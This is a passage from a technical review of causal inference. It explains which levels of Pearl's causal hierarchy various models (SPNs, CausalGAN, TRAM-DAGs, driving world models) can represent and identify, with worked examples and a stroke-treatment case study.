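Observational data determine every answer at level 2 if the analyst has the correct causal graph, the model is Markovian, and every combination of values has some chance of occurring. If the graph includes hidden common causes, the data determine only some of these answers.

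Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, describe the goal as agreement among all models that satisfy the assumptions. They note that observational data and a Markovian graph can achieve this for all of level 2 but not for level 3. For example, every mixture of the two coin rules has the same graph, a single arrow from X to Y with no hidden common cause, but the counterfactual answer is p, which can be anything between 0 and 1.

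To answer level 3 queries, an analyst usually has to assume something about the mechanisms. In the coin example, one such assumption is that changing X from 0 to 1 never changes Y from 1 to 0. The xor rule violates this whenever U=1, so p must be 0, and Y would have stayed at 0 in the case with X=0 and Y=0. This answer comes entirely from the assumption, because every trial would give the same results whether it was true or false. Chen and Du prove that stronger conditions on the mechanisms can determine every level 3 answer.

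### How much information is missing

The Causal Hierarchy Theorem establishes that the lower levels leave out some information, but not how much. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures the missing information in bits, as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs all of a model's answers to a set of higher-level queries, given all its answers at the lower level. The main tool is a counting argument. A string of k bits can single out one possibility among at most 2^k, so if N sets of higher-level answers are compatible with the same lower-level answers, specifying the right one generally takes about log₂ N bits.

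Emadi applied this to several families of models with yes-or-no variables, and two of these families extend the coin examples. In the first family, one variable is a fair coin and each of the others copies some other variable, so that the links form a tree. Whatever the tree, an observer sees only that all the variables agree. Setting one variable to 0 reveals part of the tree, because every variable that copies it, directly or through others, also becomes 0.

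The second family has a fair coin, a layer of variables that copy it, and a layer of outputs. Each output is 1 only if the coin and a hidden subset of the copies are all 1. Without interventions, all of these variables have the same value too.

The other two families concern level 3. The first consists of separate pairs of coins, and each pair follows either Y := U or Y := X xor U. In the second, each output is the xor of a hidden selection of input coins and a private coin of its own. The private coin makes the output look like a fair coin in every experiment, whichever inputs it depends on.

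| Family, with about 20 variables | Answers already known | Answers still missing | Extra bits, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of copies | Level 1 | Level 2 | 82 |
| Two layers with hidden links | Level 1 | Level 2 | 100 |
| Separate pairs of coins | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | 10 |
| Hidden selections of input coins | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | 100 |

In the second and fourth families, the number of missing bits grows with the square of the number of variables, even though a fixed-length program can describe all the known answers. In the two-layer family, the number of missing bits stays about the same even if each interventional probability may be wrong by almost 0.25.

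However many observations someone has, they can do no better than guess blindly at the hidden links in that family. Ten well-chosen interventions would reveal all the links among 21 variables, but no number of interventions would reveal anything about the hidden rules in the two level 3 families.

Emadi also calculated how far assumptions reduce the gap between levels 1 and 2. If the graph is known, there are no hidden common causes, and every combination of values can occur, the gap shrinks to a constant number of bits. The last condition matters because data contain no information about how a mechanism responds to inputs that never occur together. If there are hidden common causes, the gap can grow in proportion to the number of variables even when the graph is known.

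Emadi designed these families to have large gaps, so the figures are not estimates for typical medical or economic data. When each variable has only a few direct causes and the mechanisms come from a fixed list, the gap grows much more slowly, at most in proportion to n log n for n variables.

### Three senses of "can answer"

The claim that a model can answer a query may mean any of three things.

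1. **The model can represent an answer.** A table of recovery rates with and without treatment cannot represent what would have happened to a particular patient, because it has no noise term to carry over from the actual world to the imagined one. An NCM can represent answers at all three levels.
2. **The data and the assumptions fix the answer.** This is what it means for a query to be identifiable. It depends on whether some other model satisfies the same assumptions and fits the same data but gives a different answer. Xia and colleagues' algorithm searches for such a model. In the example with X and U, the level 3 query fails this test even when the results of every experiment are known.
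3. **The answer for an individual is one value and not a spread.** The field that yielded 6 with extra fertiliser would have yielded exactly 4 without it. For an untreated patient who died in the drug example, the answer is a 2% chance of survival with the drug, because the evidence leaves open whether the patient had natural resistance.

The drug example meets the first two conditions but not the third. Its SCM is fully known, so the 2% figure is exact, but it is still a probability and does not determine what would have happened to any one patient. Better data on the same variables would not change the figure. Only recording something new, such as each patient's resistance, could reduce the uncertainty.

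The coin example shows the opposite failure. A network that learned Y := U would predict that Y would certainly have stayed at 0, and one that learned Y := X xor U would predict that Y would certainly have become 1. A user who trained only one network would see a definite answer, although the data are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1 that Y would have become 1.

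## Which levels a model's design can represent

The parts of a model usually show the highest level it can represent. A level 1 query requires only a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values. A level 2 query requires a way to get a new distribution for each intervention. A level 3 query requires functions and noise terms, because abduction infers the noise in the actual world and prediction reuses it in the imagined one.

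The coin rules Y := U and Y := X xor U, with X and U independent fair coins, illustrate the difference. Both rules give the same joint distribution, in which each combination of X and Y has probability 1/4. A causal Bayesian network adds an arrow from X to Y and a table with the chance of Y=1 for each value of X. It can answer a query about do(X=1), but both entries in its table are 1/2 under either rule, and it cannot represent what Y would have been in the same case with a different X. An SCM can, because it contains U and the rule.

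Yang and Bareinboim's diet graph could represent a model at any level, so having arrows is not enough to put a model at level 2. In an ordinary Bayesian network, which is at level 1, the arrows compactly describe a joint distribution, and reversing the arrow between the coins would change nothing. In a causal Bayesian network, the arrows also determine what each intervention does.

### Expressiveness at a level

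A model may be able to compute an answer at some level without being able to represent the right one. Xia and colleagues therefore define expressiveness for a whole class of models. Let L_i(M) stand for all of a model M's answers at level i. A class is expressive at level i if, for every SCM M*, it contains some model M with

L_i(M) = L_i(M*)

The definition does not require that training would find this model.

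The condition "for every SCM" is hard to meet. Markovian SCMs have functions and noise terms, so they can produce answers at level 3, but as a class they are not expressive even at level 2. In the diet example, the true answer was 47%, but a Markovian model that fits the records gives either 38% or 52%, depending on the direction of its arrow.

Many neural networks that estimate treatment effects fall short of level 2 expressiveness for a similar reason. They assume that adjusting for recorded variables can remove all confounding. This is impossible in a version of the diet example given by Xia and colleagues, because the common cause of diet and blood pressure is hidden. However, diet affects blood pressure only through sodium intake, which is recorded, so an NCM with the correct graph recovers the 47% from observational data. An estimator limited to adjustment cannot represent this situation.

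### Models of a joint distribution

Most generative models represent only level 1. These include ordinary image generators and normalizing flows, which turn simple noise into realistic data through a series of reversible steps. If a flow were trained on the fertiliser data, the average harvest among the generated fields with X=1 would be 3.5, as in the data. The flow has no separate function for X that a user could replace, so it can't produce the average of 2 that would follow do(X=1).

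A level 1 model can still help to answer a level 2 query if someone supplies the causal reasoning. For the fertiliser example, an analyst who knows the graph and has records of soil quality can use the formula

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The model provides the probabilities on the right. With X=1, the average harvest on soil of quality z is 2 + 3z, and averaging this over all soils gives 2. If fertiliser affected soil quality instead of the reverse, the analyst would need a different formula, but the same flow would still fit the data.

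### Models of interventions

In its simplest form, a causal Bayesian network has one table per variable, with that variable's probabilities given its parents. To intervene on some variables, a user drops their tables and multiplies the others:

P(v | do(x)) = Π P(v_i | pa_i), over all variables V_i that the intervention does not set

This works when there are no hidden common causes. A more general version keeps a whole collection of interventional distributions along with the graph.

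Xia and colleagues describe an extreme design of this kind, with a separate generator for every possible intervention. It is expressive at level 2 by construction but impractical. With 20 yes-or-no variables, each of which could be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, it would need 3^20 generators, or about 3.5 billion. Training one generator on observations would also give no information about the others, because the design has no simple way to impose the constraints that a causal graph places on them. Even a complete set would not reach level 3, because nothing links a case from one generator to the same case in another.

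The interventional sum-product network (iSPN) replaces all these generators with a single adjustable model. The adjustable part is a sum-product network (SPN), which builds a joint distribution from simple pieces. Its leaves hold distributions of single variables, its product nodes multiply pieces that cover different variables, and its sum nodes take weighted averages. For two coins that always match, the SPN is

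½ × I(X=0) × I(Y=0) + ½ × I(X=1) × I(Y=1)

where I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. To find P(X=1), we set both of the Y terms to 1, so that Y can have any value, and get ½ × 0 × 1 + ½ × 1 × 1 = ½. Questions of this kind take one pass through the network, so the time grows only in proportion to the number of connections.

The sum is only a device for calculation, although it looks like a hidden coin that sets both X and Y. Papantonis and Belle (2020), in *Interventions and Counterfactuals in Tractable Probabilistic Models*, converted SPNs into Bayesian networks and found that the resulting graphs attributed all the correlations to hidden factors. Such graphs can't be used to work out how the observed variables affect one another.

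Zečević, Dhami and colleagues (2021), in *Interventional Sum-Product Networks*, avoided the problem by keeping the causal graph outside the SPN. A neural network receives the graph as a grid of 0s and 1s, without the arrows into the variable that the intervention sets. It outputs the SPN's weights and leaf distributions, and the SPN then gives the distribution of all the variables after the intervention. In one example, the variables are age, nutrition, health and mobility, and a badly designed vaccine changes people's health at random. Health then no longer depends on age or nutrition, though it still affects mobility, so the neural network receives the graph without the arrows from age and nutrition to health.

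An iSPN needs interventional data because its neural network takes the altered graph as input and has to learn the right output from samples collected under that intervention. A causal Bayesian network can instead calculate the new distribution from the old one, since removing an arrow has a fixed mathematical effect. To train an iSPN, someone must run or simulate the experiments and record which variable each one set. For an intervention missing from the training data, the iSPN's answer is an extrapolation. *χSPN* (2024) extends the approach to mixed data.

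The interventional graph autoencoder (iVGAE), introduced in *Relating Graph Neural Networks to Structural Causal Models* (2021), also stops at level 2. An autoencoder compresses data into hidden codes and then reconstructs it, and the iVGAE passes information between variables along the arrows of a causal graph. A user intervenes by deleting the arrows into a variable and setting its value. The paper shows that no iVGAE can match an SCM at level 3. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) adds that the model cannot average over the noise terms. *VACA* (2021) also uses a graph autoencoder but aims to answer counterfactual queries too, so the name of an architecture does not determine which levels a model can represent.

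### A taxonomy of three classes

In *A Taxonomy for Inference in Causal Model Families*, Zečević, Dhami and Kersting (2022) sorted models into three classes and compared the time they need. A later version appeared in a journal as *Not All Causal Inference Is the Same* (2023).

| Class | Examples | Highest level | Time to compute one mechanism | Time for marginal inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
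| Non-causal | Linear regression, image classifiers, ordinary GANs | 1 | None defined | Polynomial |
| Non-causal | SPN | 1 | None defined | Linear |
| Partially causal | CausalGAN, CausalVAE, iVGAE | 2 | None defined | Polynomial |
| Partially causal | iSPN | 2 | None defined | Linear |
| Structural | NCM, Deep SCM | 3 | Polynomial | Intractable |
| Structural | SCM with SPNs as mechanisms | 3 | Linear | Intractable |

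Marginal inference finds the probability of some variables by summing over all the others. "Linear" and "polynomial" describe how the time this takes grows with the size of the model, and "intractable" means that no known method keeps the growth polynomial in every case. Deep SCM is the model Pawlowski and colleagues applied to brain scans. Causal Bayesian networks are partially causal, but marginal inference in them is generally intractable too.

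### Where CausalGAN belongs

CausalGAN is the most doubtful placement in the table. A GAN (generative adversarial network) consists of a generator, which turns random noise into data, and an adversary, which learns to tell the generated data from real data. Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues (2017), in *CausalGAN*, wired the generator like a causal graph. If X and Y both affect Z, for example, the generator computes

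X := f_X(U_X)

Y := f_Y(U_Y)

Z := f_Z(X, Y, U_Z)

with a separate, independent noise term for each variable. Kocaoglu and colleagues applied this to photos of faces with yes-or-no labels such as "male" and "mustache". They first trained a generator for the labels and then another that produces a face to match them.

Kocaoglu and colleagues use a graph with an arrow from sex to mustache. If a user picks out the generated cases with a mustache, the faces are men's, as in the training photos. If the user instead sets the mustache label to 1, the mix of men and women stays the same, so some of the faces are women with mustaches. The method assumes that the graph is correct and that there are no hidden common causes. The theoretical guarantee also requires every combination of labels to have some chance of occurring, so it does not cover women with mustaches. The researchers were surprised that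 the images of women with mustaches came out well.

The three equations above have exactly the form of an SCM, so the taxonomy's classification of CausalGAN as having no defined mechanisms is hard to accept. CausalGAN does lack a method of abduction. It can generate photos, but it cannot calculate the probability of a given photo and has no procedure for finding the noise that would have produced it. For the labels alone, a user could generate many cases, keep those that match the evidence, and rerun them with the same noise and one label changed. This would not work for photos, because practically no generated face would match a given photo exactly.

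So the label generator can represent level 3 answers, but its training does not ensure that they are correct. The assumptions that Kocaoglu and colleagues make determine its level 2 answers but not its level 3 answers, so it might learn either rule from the coin data. The taxonomy's "level 2" therefore correctly describes which of CausalGAN's answers a user has reason to trust, but understates what its design can represent.

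*From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) places CausalGAN higher, among methods that enable "counterfactual generation". This is a looser use of "counterfactual", since a picture of a random woman with a mustache is a sample from a level 2 distribution. A level 3 answer would show how the woman in a particular photo would have looked with a mustache.

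### The cost of a full SCM

Zečević and colleagues proved that marginal inference in SCMs is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a method that is always fast. Their proof uses 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with a list of conditions that each involve three yes-or-no variables, such as "A or B or not C". The task is to decide whether any assignment of values satisfies all the conditions.

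A puzzle can be turned into an SCM by making each of its variables a fair coin. Each condition becomes a variable that is 1 if the coins satisfy it, and a final variable X is 1 only if every condition holds. P(X=1) is then above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could quickly calculate this probability in every SCM could quickly solve every such puzzle.

P(X=1) is a level 1 query, so the difficulty does not come from counterfactuals. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022) confirms that level 3 adds little difficulty once the SCM is fully known. The standard method for counterfactuals uses a twin network, two copies of the model, one for each world, that share noise terms. The time for exact inference depends largely on the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far it is from being a tree. A twin network's treewidth is at most one more than twice the original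 model's, so if levels 1 and 2 are manageable for a given SCM, level 3 is too.

The theorem of Zečević and colleagues is about exact answers in the worst case, so it is a weaker argument against using SCMs with neural mechanisms for real applications than they took it to be. A user can estimate a probability by running the SCM many times with fresh noise, and an estimate from 10,000 runs will usually be within about one percentage point of the exact answer, however many variables there are. But sampling fails for very rare events. If a puzzle with 100 coins had a single solution, fewer than one run in 10^30 would produce it. Abduction by sampling has the same weakness when the evidence is so detailed that almost no runs match it.

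They also timed NCMs on chains of variables, in which each variable affects only the next, and found that the running time grew exponentially with the length of the chain. Chains are an easy case because a program can work out the probabilities one link at a time, so the growth came from how they computed the answers, not from the difficulty of the problem. Replacing the neural networks with SPNs made each mechanism faster to compute but did not remove the exponential growth.

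A separate difficulty arises when the SCM is unknown. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (Ganian, Gründel and Wietheger, 2025) studies the problem of deciding whether any SCM could satisfy a given list of probability statements, which is NP-hard even for the simplest level 1 statements. The level does matter here, because the paper gives efficient methods for some level 1 problems with a simple enough structure and shows that these methods almost certainly do not extend to level 2. The paper also handles some level 3 statements when there are only a few variables with a few values each.

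### Driving world models

Some of the newest systems said to answer counterfactual queries are driving world models, which generate video of what a car's camera would see. Given a short recording and a path for the car to follow, the model generates the next frames. The developers of one such model, Vista, say it has a "counterfactual reasoning ability".

In August 2026, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, argued that this procedure reaches level 2 at most. Suppose a recording shows a car approaching a junction, where another car then pulls out of a side street. The level 3 question is what the camera would have recorded in this same episode if the first car had sped up. The model sees only the frames before the change of action and the new path, so it has no information about whether the other car pulled out. In symbols, with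 H for the earlier frames, F for what actually followed and a for the new action, the two queries are

P(Y_a | H, F) for the counterfactual

P(Y | H, a) for the model's prediction

Even level 2 requires the further assumption that the driver's action carries no information about the surroundings beyond what is already in H. The model's prediction matches P(Y | H, do(a)) only if this holds. In ordinary driving records, people often brake because of something the earlier frames do not show. A model trained on these records may learn that pedestrians are likely to appear after braking, which is a level 1 association.

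To answer the level 3 question about the recorded episode with Vista, a user would first have to find noise consistent with what happened in that episode. Vista starts from random noise, and keeping that noise fixed while changing the path would only give two versions of an invented episode.

Nobody can film the same real episode twice, so Zhang and colleagues used a driving simulator called CARLA. In each of 186 cases, they recorded what happened, then replayed the same world with the car speeding up, slowing down or stopping. This replay is the true counterfactual. They also recorded an uneventful version, in which the car took the same new action but the other vehicle did nothing unusual. Their score measures which of these two videos a prediction resembles more. It is 0 if the prediction is identical to the uneventful version, 1 if it is identical to the true counterfactual, and 0.5 if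 it is equally similar to both.

The world models Vista and DrivingWorld were tested first in the usual way and then with a method that also used the recorded outcome. This method estimates the distance of everything visible in the recording, works out how the scene would look from the car's new position, and has the world model fill in the rest. The world model doesn't need retraining.

| Event | Vista, usual method | Vista, with the recorded outcome | DrivingWorld, usual method | DrivingWorld, with the recorded outcome |
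|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emerges from a side street | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Car ahead cuts in | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Car ahead brakes | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All cases | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

The low scores do not show that the models are bad at level 2. If the earlier frames give no sign that a car is about to emerge, a video without one may be a good level 2 prediction, even though it doesn't answer the question about this episode. The models may also have scored lower because the simulator's graphics differ from their training footage.

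The improvement came almost entirely from the recorded outcome. Moving the visible evidence to the new viewpoint gave scores of 0.68 for Vista and 0.67 for DrivingWorld before the world model filled any gaps. In a separate check, using frames from half a second too early cut the scores to about 0.4.

Geometry can replace abduction in this test because each prediction covers only one second and the other vehicles follow a script whatever the first car does. Over a longer period, other drivers would react, and copying their recorded movements would give the wrong answer. A model would then have to infer what those drivers were like and predict how they would have responded.

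## Answering interventional questions with continuous, discrete and mixed data

A model with a separate mechanism for each variable can answer an interventional (level 2) query by simulation. If the model is Markovian, observational data and a causal graph are enough, whether the variables are continuous, discrete or mixed. The procedure has four steps.

1. **Fix the graph.** It comes mainly from knowledge of the subject, because the data alone rarely determine it.
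2. **Fit each variable given its direct causes.** For example, a network learns how harvests are distributed for each combination of fertiliser and soil quality.
3. **Replace the mechanism of the intervened variable** with a constant, and leave the others as they are.
4. **Sample in causal order**, so that every variable comes after its causes. Each value is a random draw from the variable's fitted distribution, given the values already drawn.

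Repeating the last step many times produces a simulated population, and the answer to the query is an average or a proportion over that population.

In the fertiliser example, a user can estimate E[Y | do(X=1)] by drawing a soil quality Z from the standard normal distribution, setting X to 1, and drawing a harvest from a normal distribution with mean 2 + 3Z and variance 1. A field with Z=0.4 gets a harvest of 3.2 on average. Over many simulated fields, Z averages 0, so the harvest averages 2, the correct answer. To simulate ordinary observations, the user would instead draw X from its distribution given Z.

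Each draw depends on earlier ones, so errors can build up along a chain of causes. In *Causal normalizing flows*, Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023) describe this as a weakness of methods that train a separate network for each variable. They use one network for the whole system instead.

### Why the type of variable does not matter

The simulation draws from the same product that a causal Bayesian network calculates from its tables, with one factor P(v_i | pa_i) for each variable that the intervention does not set. This formula is usually called the truncated factorization, though *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks* also gives the names "truncated product" and "manipulation theorem". The formula does not require tables; for a continuous variable, the factor is a probability density.

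De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, gives a short argument for a dose and a health outcome, and the same reasoning applies to any variable V := f(PA, U) in a Markovian model. The causes PA depend only on other noise terms, and U is independent of those, so U is independent of PA. Among cases observed with PA=pa, U therefore has its usual distribution, and V is distributed like f(pa, U). If someone sets the causes to pa instead, V is again f(pa, U), with the same function and the same noise distribution. Hence

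P(V | PA=pa) = P(V | do(PA=pa))

Every factor in the product is therefore the same before and after the intervention, and observational data are enough to estimate it.

The argument applies to any kind of value f returns, such as a blood pressure, a yes or no, or a school grade. De Lara also allows variables that are neither purely discrete nor purely continuous, such as daily rainfall, which is exactly zero on many days and can take any positive value on the others. *A Mathematical Introduction to Causality* (Forré and Mooij, 2025) develops the measure theory needed to treat such cases rigorously.

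The analyst doesn't have to find the true function to answer interventional queries. The coin rules Y := U and Y := X xor U give the same interventional distributions, so a network that learned the wrong rule would still answer every such query correctly.

### How a TRAM-DAG represents a variable

The TRAM-DAG, the system that Sick and Dürr introduced, applies this procedure to continuous, ordinal and binary variables. "TRAM" is short for transformation model, and "DAG" for directed acyclic graph, which is what a causal graph is. Each variable X has a function h that increases with x and satisfies

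P(X ≤ x | causes) = F_U(h(x | causes))

F_U is the cumulative distribution of the noise term, so F_U(u) is the probability that the noise is at most u. Sick and Dürr use the standard logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped and has F_U(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The function h contains all the information about how X depends on its causes.

For a continuous variable, h is built from a Bernstein polynomial, which is a weighted sum of fixed smooth curves:

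1/(M+1) × Σ θ_k Be_k(x), for k = 0 to M

Each curve Be_k has one peak, and the peaks are evenly spaced over the range of x. If each weight θ_k is larger than the one before, the sum increases with x. With enough curves, the sum can approximate the h of any continuous distribution as closely as needed. To sample X, the program draws a noise value u and finds the x at which h(x | causes) = u.

For an ordinal variable, h is a list of cut-points that divide the noise scale into intervals, one for each category. A variable with four categories has three cut-points, and a binary variable has one. The program draws u and returns the category whose interval contains it.

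Suppose a harvest is graded poor, fair or good, the cut-points without fertiliser are −1 and 1, and fertiliser lowers both by 1.

| | Cut-points | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without fertiliser | −1 and 1 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| With fertiliser | −2 and 0 | 12% | 38% | 50% |

The cut-points require an order, so an unordered variable such as blood group can be a cause in a TRAM-DAG but not an outcome. This limit comes from the TRAM-DAG design and not from the truncated factorization, which would also work with a network that outputs one probability for each blood group.

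To handle discrete variables, Javaloy and colleagues add a random number between 0 and 1 to each whole-number value and treat the result as continuous. They recover the original value by rounding down.

### Intercepts and shifts

In a TRAM-DAG, h is the sum of an intercept, which depends on x, and shifts, which depend only on the causes. The user chooses how each cause enters h.

- A **simple intercept** is the same whatever the causes are. A **complex intercept** has weights or cut-points that a neural network calculates from the causes, so the whole shape of the distribution can change with them.
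- A **linear shift** adds β times the cause, so one number describes the effect. A **complex shift** adds a curve γ of the cause, which a neural network learns and the user can plot.

In the graded example, the fertiliser's effect is a linear shift with β = −1. The model would need a complex intercept for a fertiliser that made both very good and very bad harvests more common, because a shift moves all the cut-points in the same direction.

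Many standard regressions are special cases. *Randomization-Based Nonparanormal Adjusted Marginal Inference* (2026) explains that a linear h with normal noise gives linear regression, and that cut-points with logistic noise give logistic regression when there are two categories and the proportional odds model when there are more.

With complex intercepts, the choice of noise distribution affects only how to interpret the shifts, not how well the model can fit. Sick and Dürr state this without the condition on intercepts, but it is not true in general. For example, the original harvest equation, Y := 2X + 3Z + U_Y, has normal noise. If F_U is also normal, h is y − 2x − 3z, a simple intercept plus two linear shifts. If F_U is logistic, no sum of a simple intercept and shifts gives exactly the same distribution.

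One recommendation is to start with a flexible model and simplify it as long as it predicts data not used in training about as well, measured by the probability it assigns to that data.

### Tests on simulated data

To test how well TRAM-DAGs fit observations, Sick and Dürr used a benchmark with three continuous variables. X1 comes half the time from a normal distribution centred on −2 and half the time from one centred on 1.5, so it has two peaks. The others are

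X2 := −X1 + U2

X3 := X1 + 0.25 × X2 + U3

with standard normal noise. Samples from the trained TRAM-DAG closely matched the data, including both peaks. Javaloy and colleagues' causal normalizing flow, in its default form, missed them.

The default flow uses affine transformations, a + b × u, which can shift and stretch the noise u but cannot change the shape of its distribution. X1 has no causes, so if its noise has one peak, X1 will have one peak too, however long the flow is trained. When Sick and Dürr tried a flow built from splines, which are flexible curves made of short pieces, it did about as well as the TRAM-DAG. The advantage over the default flow therefore came from flexible transformations, which TRAM-DAGs share with other designs. Javaloy and colleagues had tested their flow on a version of the benchmark in which X1 had only one peak, and it could fit that version.

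For level 2, Sick and Dürr set X2 to −3, −2 and 0 and compared each model's distribution of X3 with the true one. Among cases observed with X2=−3, X3 averages about 1.5, because such a low X2 usually comes from a high X1. After do(X2=−3), X1 keeps its usual average of −0.25, so X3 averages −0.25 − 0.75 = −1. The TRAM-DAG reproduced the interventional distributions, but the affine flow again failed to reproduce their shape. An affine flow could still get the averages right here, since the equations for X2 and X3 are affine, so its poor fit may matter less for queries about averages than for queries about the full distribution.

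Sick and Dürr also tested whether TRAM-DAGs recover known effects. With three continuous variables and 40,000 simulated cases, the estimates of three linear shifts were 1.98, −0.21 and 0.26, compared with true values of 2, −0.2 and 0.3. They then replaced the third variable with a four-category ordinal one. The model's distributions closely matched the true ones, with and without an intervention, both when all the effects were linear shifts and when one was an exponential curve that the model represented with a complex shift.

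These experiments mainly show that the training works, because the graph was correct and the model could represent every true effect. The method's reference software, the *tramdag* package on PyPI, includes a harder test that uses mixed data on artificial stroke patients, with a treatment effect that varies with age.

| Method | Estimated increase in the chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|
| True average effect | 10.4 points |
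| Comparing treated and untreated patients directly | 30.3 points |
| TRAM-DAG with only linear shifts | 7.6 points |
| TRAM-DAG with complex shifts and intercepts | 10.1 points |

Even the model with only linear shifts removed most of the error from confounding, but its rigid form caused a smaller error.

### Odds ratios for a population

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. With logistic noise, adding one unit to a cause with a linear shift β multiplies the odds of X ≤ x by exp(β) for every cutoff x, if the other causes stay the same. In the graded example, fertiliser multiplies both the odds of a poor harvest and the odds of a poor or fair one by exp(−1), or about 0.37.

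Sick and Dürr write that exp(β) also gives the change in the odds for a whole population after an intervention, even if the intervention alters the other causes. To illustrate this, they used a model in which X1 is the only cause of X2 and β is 2. They simulated 40,000 cases from the model and another 40,000 with X1 raised by one unit, then counted how often X2 was at most −1 in each set.

| | X2 at most −1 | X2 above −1 |
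|---|---|---|
| As usual | 744 | 39,256 |
| X1 one unit higher | 5,119 | 34,881 |

The odds ratio is (5,119/34,881) / (744/39,256) = 7.74, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.16 to 8.38. The interval includes exp(2), which is 7.39.

But the claim is false in general, because odds ratios change when we average over different cases. Suppose that X1 is −1 in half of the cases and 1 in the other half, and that h at the chosen cutoff is 2 × X1. Adding one unit to X1 changes the chance that X2 is at or below the cutoff as follows.

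| | Cases that start with X1=−1 | Cases that start with X1=1 | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12% | 88% | 50% |
| After | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| Odds multiplied by | 7.39 | 7.39 | 2.86 |

The odds rise by a factor of exp(2) in each half of the population but by a factor of only 2.86 overall.

The discrepancy nearly disappears when the event is rare, because the odds then almost equal the probability, and probabilities average without distortion. With a much lower cutoff, where h is −6 + 2 × X1, the chance in the same population rises from 0.9% to 6.1%, and the odds ratio is 7.0. Sick and Dürr's cutoff was also an easy case, since only 1.9% of the usual cases were below it. A cutoff near the middle of the distribution would have been a stricter test.

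The part of the claim about other causes fails for a different reason. Suppose X1 and X2 both affect X3, with linear shifts of −0.2 and 0.3, and that adding one unit to X1 also raises X2 by two units. The odds for each case then change by a factor of exp(−0.2 + 2 × 0.3) = 1.49, whereas exp(−0.2) is 0.82. The coefficient of X1 would give the wrong direction for this change because it describes a controlled direct effect, with X2 held fixed. The check with 40,000 cases could not reveal this because X2 had no other cause.

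Statisticians call a measure noncollapsible if averaging changes it in this way. Wüthrich and Hothorn (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Marginal and Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, note that the shifts in transformation models, including those with normal noise, are generally noncollapsible. In *Rothman diagrams*, Kenah (2025) gives an example from a study of smoking and death among women in Newcastle. A model with an odds ratio of 1.54 in each of two age groups implies an odds ratio of 1.23 in a population divided about equally between them. The change is often smaller. In an example from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a treatment has an odds ratio of 0.61 among both smokers and non-smokers, and about 0.65 in an equal mixture of the two.

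To get the odds ratio for a population, a user can simulate the population under each intervention and calculate the ratio from the results. This ratio also includes any effects that pass through other causes. Differences between probabilities are easier to interpret because the difference for a population is the average of the differences in its subgroups.

### How the procedure fails

Poor fit is the easiest failure to detect. The user can compare samples from the model with real data held out from training, and a missing peak will be obvious. The other failures may not show up in this comparison.

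A wrong graph can fit the data perfectly. In the fertiliser example, suppose an analyst draws the arrow from fertiliser to soil quality instead of the reverse. The model correctly learns that soil quality averages X/2 when the amount of fertiliser is X. But it then predicts that do(X=1) will improve the soil by half a unit, so its answer is 2 + 3 × 1/2 = 3.5 instead of 2. Data can refute a graph only if the graph lacks some arrows, because missing arrows imply that certain variables are independent, perhaps after taking others into account. This graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so data can't refute it.

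**A hidden common cause** makes U dependent on the causes, so the argument for the truncated factorization fails. If soil quality isn't recorded, for example, it becomes part of the noise in the harvest, and the model again fits perfectly and gives 3.5. A search over models that allow for hidden common causes can show which queries are still identifiable.

**Combinations of causes that never occur** leave the model without data for part of the answer. If no farmer ever spread much fertiliser on poor soil, the records don't show what would happen there, but an average over all fields under do(X=1) includes those fields. Zečević and colleagues note that the estimate may then be undefined. A table of frequencies would show an empty cell, but a neural network outputs a number anyway by extrapolating from other fields. Exact combinations of continuous variables hardly ever repeat, so the user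 has to check whether there are enough similar cases.

A medical study shows how hard it can be to tell these failures apart. In *Estimating Individualized Treatment Effects in Acute Ischemic Stroke with Causal Transformation Models*, Herzog, Dürr and colleagues (2026) trained a TRAM-DAG on the records of 1,275 stroke patients from five European centres. The treatment was thrombectomy, the mechanical removal of a blood clot, and the outcome was disability after three months, measured on a seven-category scale. The researchers drew the graph from medical knowledge. They were unsure whether disability before the stroke affects the stroke's severity, but a statistical test showed that a graph without that arrow conflicted with the data.

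They then predicted the results of MR CLEAN, a randomized trial with 500 patients. For each trial patient, they kept the recorded age, severity and earlier disability, and calculated the chance of a good outcome without thrombectomy, do(T=0), and with it, do(T=1).

| | Good outcome without thrombectomy | Good outcome with thrombectomy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAM-DAG | 38.3% | 49.1% | 10.8 points |
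| Trial | 19.1% | 32.6% | 13.5 points |

The predicted difference is within the trial's 95% confidence interval, which runs from 5.1 to 21.9 points. This is weak evidence that the model removed the confounding, because the interval is wide enough to also include the raw difference of 8 points in the training data, where 47.6% of treated patients and 39.6% of untreated ones had a good outcome. A better sign is that treated trial patients with higher predicted chances of a good outcome did recover more often. Neither the trial nor the model could test whether the treatment harms some patients. The model used a single linear shift for the treatment, so its predicted effect had to be in the same direction for everyone.

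The predicted chance without thrombectomy is twice the true one, although Herzog and colleagues describe the predictions as slightly too optimistic. They suggest that differences between the training patients and the trial patients may be the cause. The predictions used each trial patient's own age, severity and earlier disability, so differences in these would not matter by themselves, but they would if the training data had too few similar patients. This is plausible for the untreated. Three quarters of the untreated patients in the training data had a severity score of 16 or less, while the median among untreated trial patients was 18. The treated patients in the two groups were more alike in severity, yet their predicted chance was also too high, by 16.5 points. The two groups therefore probably also differed in something that affects recovery and is missing from the graph.

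## Testing with a neural model whether a question has a single answer

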